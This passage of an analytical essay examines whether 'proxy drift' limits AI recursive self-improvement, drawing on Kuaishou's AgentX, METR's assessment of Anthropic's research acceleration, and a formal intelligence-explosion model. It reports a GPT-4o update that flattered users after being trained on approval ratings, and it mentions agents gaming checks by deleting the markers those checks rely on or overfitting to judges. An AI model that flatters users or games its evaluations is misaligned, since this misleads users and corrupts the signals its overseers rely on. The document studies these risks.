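The Chinese video company Kuaishou uses a similar system. *AgentX* (2026) describes three weeks in which three AI workers proposed, coded and tested changes to its recommendations. They produced 374 ideas, of which 100 reached live tests and ten qualified for full release. If Kuaishou used the common 5% standard for statistical significance, about two of those ten could have had no real effect and passed by chance.

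Real users were scarce. Of the 268 ideas that failed the check before coding, 64.7% failed because another experiment was already using the same setting or the same group of users. The AI workers could generate ideas far faster than the company could test them. Better scheduling might have helped, but a better language model would not have fixed the problem.

A separate study in the same paper shows that live tests can filter out many models that pass an offline test. The system combined designs from published research into new recommendation models, and 104 of them beat a simplified version of Kuaishou's own model on public data. Kuaishou tested 22 of the 104 on users. Five had positive results, and the company released two. It didn't also test a sample of the models that lost offline, so the results don't show how much better the offline winners were than a random choice. Still, a loop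 that accepted all 22 on their offline scores would mostly have accepted changes with no proven benefit.

The part of AgentX that improves its AI workers doesn't use live tests. It rewrites one worker's instructions, runs the old and new versions on the same past tasks, and has a language model score both. Over five rounds, the score of the worker that proposes ideas rose from 75% to 98%. This part of the system is the closest to recursive self-improvement, but it relies on a language model's score, the kind of proxy that grounding was supposed to replace.

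### What customers reward

Real outcomes can differ from what the operators want. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

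OpenAI ran a live comparison before the release, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers. User approval was therefore part of both the training target and the check on the result. A second set of users would not have exposed the problem if they had the same short-term preference for praise.

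Users and critics very quickly exposed the flattery that the smaller test had missed once the update reached everyone. OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process. This fits the view of drift as a tax, though some of the harm fell on the public. The correction might have taken much longer if the problem had been harder to see than exaggerated praise.

Paid-work benchmarks are meant to measure a model's economic value before its release. In GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, experts compare AI and human work on tasks from 44 occupations without knowing which is which. The best model at launch matched or beat the human work in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a month later, used 240 complete freelance projects. The best AI agent tested finished only 2.5% of them to an acceptable standard.

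Newer systems have presumably moved well beyond both figures, but at launch the two tests gave very different impressions of AI, even though both were based on paid work and came out at almost the same time. This was largely because GDPval uses clearly specified tasks and the Remote Labor Index uses whole projects. Both tests rely on experts to judge the finished work, not on actual sales, so a loop that trained against either could learn to please the judges or overfit to the tasks, as with any other benchmark.

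Actual revenue doesn't depend on expert judges, but it measures capability even less directly. *AgentX* reports that advertising revenue rose 4.7% in one test after the system boosted certain adverts for users who seemed likely to want them. That was useful to Kuaishou, but it doesn't show whether the AI workers had become more capable. An AI company's revenue also depends on its prices, its marketing and how many computers it has available. If revenue rises over a quarter in which the company made hundreds of changes, the company can learn almost nothing from the rise about which changes to keep.

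### How many trials a small gain needs

Most single improvements are small, which makes them expensive to detect. Suppose that one version of a system succeeds on a share $p_1$ of its attempts and another on a share $p_2$. The usual standard accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. The number of trials needed for each version is approximately

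$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting an improvement half as large takes about four times as many trials, because the difference is squared in the denominator. The table gives the results for a service that records 10,000 usable outcomes a day and runs one test at a time.

| Success rates compared | Trials per version | Length of test | Tests a year |
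|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,600 | 8 hours | About 1,200 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 | 8 days | About 46 |
| 50% and 50.1% | 3.9 million | 2 years | Fewer than one |

YouTube can detect gains of less than a tenth of a percent because it has billions of users. Few other organisations could detect gains that small. A company selling specialist AI systems to a hundred hospitals would need either much larger improvements or tests other than sales.

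The same formula helps explain why AgentX evaluates changes to its AI workers by replaying old tasks. About 10% of the workers' live tests succeeded. Suppose new instructions would raise this to 15%, a very good improvement. Confirming it would take nearly 700 live tests with each set of instructions. At the deployment's average pace, that would take about nine months, which is too long for a self-improvement loop to wait before accepting a single change.

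A loop doesn't have to meet those standards, though. It could accept whichever version was ahead and tolerate some mistakes. With 5,000 trials for each version, one eighth of the number in the table, a version that is truly one percentage point better will come out ahead about 84% of the time. Under Gao and colleagues' variance formula, independent, normally distributed errors reduce each gain by a fixed share without stopping progress. Random variation over thousands of customers produces errors close to that kind.

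Operators can also reduce the noise. AgentX adjusts for how users behaved before the test began, when it has the data. In its offline experiments, it requires evidence that a change worked for the reason given. One new component appeared to improve a recommendation model slightly, but the training records showed that it had hardly been active. The system did not record the gain, fixed the fault, and then measured an improvement about seven times as large. The check used almost no resources compared with another live test.

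None of these methods corrects a measure that is wrong on average. A million thumbs-up ratings measure approval more precisely than a thousand, but they are no closer to measuring whether the advice was good.

### What the waiting costs

The size of the tax depends on how long the loop must wait for each outside result. In the earlier invented example, the loop's real gain starts at 1 unit and shrinks by a fifth each round. Here, each round takes a day, and the loop stands idle during each outside test, which restores the proxy completely. The operators choose the number of working days between tests that gives the fastest progress. The third column repeats the calculation for a loop that works ten times as fast, with outside tests that take as long as before.

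| Length of outside test | Real gain per day | Real gain per day if research is ten times faster | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.96 | 7.4 | 7.8 times |
| 3 days | 0.42 | 1.12 | 2.6 times |
| 2 weeks | 0.19 | 0.31 | 1.6 times |
| 2 months | 0.065 | 0.080 | 1.2 times |

Without drift, the slower loop would gain 1 unit a day and the faster one 10. A one-hour test therefore slows the slower loop by only 4%, while a two-week test cuts its speed to about a fifth. Drift is a tax in every row, but it takes a larger share of progress as research speeds up. With a two-week test, a loop cannot average more than about 0.36 units a day, however fast its researchers work.

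Improvements to running time fit the top row, where drift would barely slow an intelligence explosion. Live product tests fall in the middle. An eight-week laboratory study falls in the bottom row, where researchers who work ten times faster get only a fifth more done.

The example is pessimistic because a real laboratory would keep working while it waited for test results. It could also test many candidates at once, as YouTube and Kuaishou do. That would raise the gain in every row, but a change that depends on the previous test's result would still have to wait for it. The example is optimistic in assuming that each test restores the proxy completely, since a live test can miss a flaw, as it did when the flattering GPT-4o update passed.

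### Outcomes that come too late

For some abilities, the outside world provides no usable signal during the loop. One reason is that outcomes can be rare. In Reed's example of a system learning to become president, an election happens only once every few years, and the result depends on much more than the candidate's skill. No statistical method could tell two versions of the system apart from so few trials.

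Other outcomes arrive long after the decision. A research director may choose a line of work that succeeds three years later, or abandon one that would have succeeded. Today's systems also mostly lack the judgement to make these choices. Anthropic says that Claude is good at pursuing a goal someone else has set, but still has large gaps in choosing which goals to pursue. A self-improvement loop could judge nearly all of its engineering by measured running time and still have to rely on a language model's opinion about which research to do.

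Real-world results also can't measure abilities that nobody has yet used. If a system could do something no person or company had ever attempted, no customer behaviour could confirm it. The operators would have to deploy the system first and wait for people to find uses for it, which is close to the sceptics' argument that only deployment can supply the missing data.

Running time remains useful even then, because cheaper computing lets a laboratory train larger models and run more experiments. That could keep general ability rising even where nobody can measure it directly. But this indirect route would depend on whether extra computing power kept leading to better research decisions, which can't be determined from AlphaEvolve's timings or Anthropic's 52-fold speedup.

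## Is the acceleration measured inside AI companies real, and could it sustain itself?

Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than they were a year ago, and AI is probably a large part of the reason. The best measurement comes from METR, which estimates that progress on tasks with a clear definition of success has roughly doubled in speed. For drift to account for the whole increase, the transfer fraction would have had to fall by almost half in a year. Nothing published shows a fall that large, but Anthropic withheld most of the evidence.

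Even if the acceleration is real, it may not sustain itself. A loop that keeps only part of each gain can still keep accelerating, but only if that part outweighs the rate at which new ideas become harder to find.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

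The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges more broadly that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

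Some of the evidence comes from models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in its documentation for Haiku 5.5, a public model. METR attributes its higher figure to the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

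METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but calls this very uncertain and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Rodriguez's summary, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rival analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Both findings could be right if the extra money paid for experiments and staff instead of larger training runs, but that would be hard to reconcile with an 80% share for AI.

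Outsiders can't settle this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", in METR's words. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of what they saw. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions and said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, but did not promise to release the redacted evidence.

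People still run this loop. Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, and METR concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The assessment therefore can't show how badly a laboratory would drift if an automatic check made all the decisions.

### How much drift could imitate the acceleration

METR warns that the index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software or a language model can grade, and not extend to "messy" work. If so, proxy drift would be affecting the whole company.

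Constant drift would not distort the comparison, though. If real capability had always risen half as fast as the index, doubling the speed of the index would still double the speed of real progress. Drift can create a false acceleration only if the transfer fraction has fallen since October 2025.

How far it would have to fall depends on which estimate is right. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

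| Measured acceleration | Source of the figure | Fall in the transfer fraction that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of the alternative analyses | 9% |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 29% |
| 1.5 | Low end of the main interval | 33% |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 47% |
| 2.8 | High end of the main interval | 64% |

A fall of 47% in one year would be out of line with the history of benchmarks, and a fall of 29% would be much easier to believe. On ImageNet the transfer fraction held steady across years of progress, and the ratio of released software to written code hardly changed as coding tools improved. But this history is only a rough guide, because nobody was training models by reinforcement learning on large numbers of automatically graded tasks at the time.

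METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first would make 1.9 an overestimate of Anthropic's own progress. METR also says that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with that period.

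The curve might also contain a jump. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of a new family of models, seemed to bring at least half a year of normal progress in two months, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. METR argues against a jump alone. In earlier data, Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The distinction between a jump and a steeper slope matters for recursion because a jump could come from a single advance that the loop cannot repeat.

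dprkay reads the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year. Naam's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain used to accompany a doubling in the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. By that rule, task lengths should now double about every two months, but METR's refreshed task suite reportedly gave a doubling time of 3.6 months for recent models. Running Models 2, 3 and 4 on the new suite would measure drift, which this comparison can't do because the two figures cover different sets of models.

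METR's November tests also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments and failed to design useful evaluations. These results show a gap at one point in time. To learn whether judgement is improving more slowly than the index, METR would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models.

### From faster models to faster researchers

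If AI has doubled the company's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers much more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Capability grows through larger training runs and better algorithms. Training compute did not accelerate, so the whole acceleration must have come from algorithms, which improved perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That range holds if compute had supplied a third to a half of earlier growth.

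Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so going 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes about 6 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra widens the range to 4 to 9 because the size of the speedup is uncertain. She raises her estimate to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

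These steps magnify any error in the index. If real progress sped up by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation implies that only about three times the labour is needed, before the final adjustment.

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff report a similar number. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

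A third estimate is based on the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled each researcher's output. He calls this his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He also assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which excludes most of the proxy drift that could affect a count of code.

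### A safety threshold that depends on the index

The size of the speedup has practical consequences for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets that threshold when capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI at less than double, but it expressed less certainty in a confidential version. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidential version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks were low but finds it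 plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

Drift makes progress look faster than it is, while saturated tests make it look slower. Anthropic said in August that its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). For a safety threshold, overestimating progress is less dangerous than underestimating it, because precautions start early. But an overestimate doesn't help show whether the loop is really gaining speed.

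### Sixteen minutes of real work

Naam's November 2026 analysis starts with records of work inside AI companies. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures for January to July on how often its models completed internal tasks of different lengths. In November, it extended the series and revised the method. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period. From these, Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Converting index scores into METR's time horizons would predict tasks of about nine hours and six hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

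These lengths are not all defined the same way. METR's figures are the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and Naam accepts that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the company figures reflect a specialist's time, the difference in definition could account for a factor of ten, and the benchmark would overstate real work at OpenAI by about 3 times instead of 33.

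The 16 minutes is also an adjusted figure. Naam raised OpenAI's own number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools the models use. An 80% standard leaves little room for such failures. Suppose a model completes half of all eight-hour tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. It would then complete 80% of two-hour tasks. If 15% of requests were impossible, it would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its horizon would drop to 30 minutes without any change in the model. Naam says the uncertainty in his adjustment does not alter his main conclusions.

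A 33-fold difference is only five doublings, or about 20 months of progress if task lengths double every four months. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth soon closes gaps of this size. More importantly, he claims that the gap is widening, because the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. If he is right, the transfer fraction in those months was well below 1. This is the most direct evidence of drift so far from inside a company.

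But it covers only four months, and researchers choose which tasks to give the models. People tend to hand over harder and vaguer jobs as a tool improves, which could hold down the success rate at every task length even as the models' ability rose. OpenAI could test this by having each new model attempt the same set of past tasks. The impossible requests are a poor explanation for slow growth. In the example above, they cut the horizon to a quarter of what it would otherwise be, but it would still double whenever the model's ability doubled.

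Naam's figures are also compatible with METR's. A researcher who delegates dozens of fifteen-minute jobs a day may work much faster, so short tasks are consistent with a doubled pace at a company where people still direct the work. They are much harder to reconcile with the idea that such a company could soon do without its researchers. The two analyses also concern different companies, because Anthropic has not published comparable data. Naam calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

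Counting discoveries is a way to check for acceleration without relying on index scores or task lengths. METR's *Notes* include an August study by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush, who examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Overfitting to benchmarks could not produce a rise in valid proofs, but more people or more computing power could. Public records also omit the discoveries most relevant to self-improvement, because companies keep their best training methods secret. And people can check results fairly easily in all three fields, so a rise there would not resolve METR's doubt about messy work.

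### When a taxed loop still runs away

Suppose the acceleration is real but drift removes part of each gain. A simple model shows when the loop could still keep accelerating.

Let $P$ be the level of the proxy, starting at 1, and let true capability be $P^t$, where $t$ is the transfer fraction. Each doubling of the proxy then brings $t$ doublings of true capability. Research effort rises in proportion to true capability. Ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling of the proxy multiplies the effort needed for the next one by $2^b$. The growth rate of the proxy is then proportional to

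$$P^{t-b}.$$

If $t$ is greater than $b$, growth speeds up as $P$ rises, and in the model $P$ becomes infinite in a finite time. This is the mathematical version of an intelligence explosion. If $t$ is smaller than $b$, progress never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

The table uses $b = 0.7$, chosen only for illustration. In three rows, the loop starts at a speed that, if constant, would double the proxy in 12 months. In the other row, it starts at half that speed.

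| Loop | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t = 1$ | 10.8 months | 4.7 months | 1.7 months | 4.8 years |
| $t = 1$, half the speed | 21.7 months | 9.4 months | 3.3 months | 9.6 years |
| $t = 0.8$ | 11.6 months | 8.8 months | 6.2 months | 14.4 years |
| $t = 0.5$ | 12.9 months | 22.4 months | 44.8 months | Never |

Halving the speed doubles the wait for the explosion and changes nothing else. With a transfer fraction of 0.8, the first doubling takes less than a month longer than it would without drift, but the total wait triples. At 0.5, the first doubling takes about two months longer, and the explosion never happens. These loops would be very hard to tell apart in their early stages, especially with margins of error like those in METR's assessment.

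A tax can therefore prevent an intelligence explosion long before it becomes a cap, because the transfer fraction only has to fall below $b$, not approach zero. A loop whose transfer fraction drifts slowly from 0.9 to 0.6 would accelerate at first and then slow down.

### Whether false gains use up ideas

The model assumes that a false gain makes the next gain harder by as much as a real one would. Suppose instead that false gains use up ideas at a fraction $s$ of the rate of real gains. Each doubling of the proxy consists of $t$ real doublings and $1-t$ false ones, so the growth rate becomes proportional to

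$$P^{\,t - b\left(t + s(1-t)\right)}.$$

With $s = 1$, this is the earlier formula. With $s = 0$, only real gains use up ideas, and the exponent is $t(1-b)$, which is positive whenever $t$ is positive and $b$ is below 1. Drift then affects only the speed. A loop with $t = 0.5$ would reach its explosion in 9.6 years, the same as a loop without drift working at half speed.

So the same transfer fraction can delay an explosion by about five years or prevent it. With $b = 0.7$ and $t = 0.5$, the loop keeps accelerating only if false gains use up ideas at less than about 43% of the rate that real gains do.

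Whether proxy drift caps recursive self-improvement or only slows it probably depends on the kind of drift. When a change scores well by luck, or an agent deletes the markers a check relies on, the good ideas are still there to find. These failures mainly waste time, unless they raise the score that later changes have to beat.

Overfitting to easily graded tasks, by contrast, can use up real ideas. Researchers may exhaust the easy improvements to training on coding and mathematics, where problems have clear answers, and find that these improvements do little for other work. METR's main caveat concerns this kind of drift, so assuming that $s$ is zero would be too optimistic.

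### How strong the loop is now

The model also assumes that doubling true capability doubles research effort. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates three steps: a higher index score brings more research labour, more labour brings more total research effort, and more effort raises the index again.

Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the first step, because a moderate rise in the index brought a large increase in labour. They strengthen the second only a little. Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without running short of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck, but a shortage could still come later. Some algorithms may also work only in larger training runs. The third step looks slightly stronger, because part of the recent speedup came from progress being easier than expected. Davidson concludes that full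 automation of AI research is a good deal closer than he had thought, but he raises his estimated chance of an intelligence explosion only moderately.

The model combines his first two steps into one number, $a$, which is how many doublings of research effort each real doubling of capability produces. If false gains use up ideas as fast as real ones, the loop accelerates when $at$ is greater than $b$. Cotra's assumption that labour and experiments matter equally makes this condition hard to meet when computing power is fixed. With $b = 0.7$, each real doubling of capability would have to produce more than 1.4 doublings of labour without drift, 1.75 at a transfer fraction of 0.8, and 2.8 at 0.5.

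This risks counting drift twice. Measuring how much extra research labour came with each point on the index would measure $a$ and $t$ together, with any drift already included. If that amount held steady over several models, drift would not be weakening the loop, whatever the true transfer fraction was. But Cotra's labour estimate is calculated from the growth of the index, so it isn't an independent measurement. The Slack polls are independent of the index, but METR gives them very little weight.

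In July, before any of these data appeared, METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham published a note, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, introducing a paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could sustain itself. In the notation used here, they were asking whether $at$ exceeds $b$. Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the ratio of $at$ to $b$, drift would hardly be the deciding factor, because removing all of it from a loop with a transfer fraction of 0.5 would only double that ratio.

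METR's central estimate of the speedup is higher than three earlier estimates. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had thought that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Anthropic's public statement in August that the factor was still below two now looks doubtful. METR's range is 1.3 to 3, however, so its low end matches the top of Greenblatt's range.

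METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The finding on data is compatible with Reed's argument that a shortage of practice material will hold AI back, because METR's evidence mostly concerns well-specified tasks such as coding, where Reed also expects companies to have enough data.
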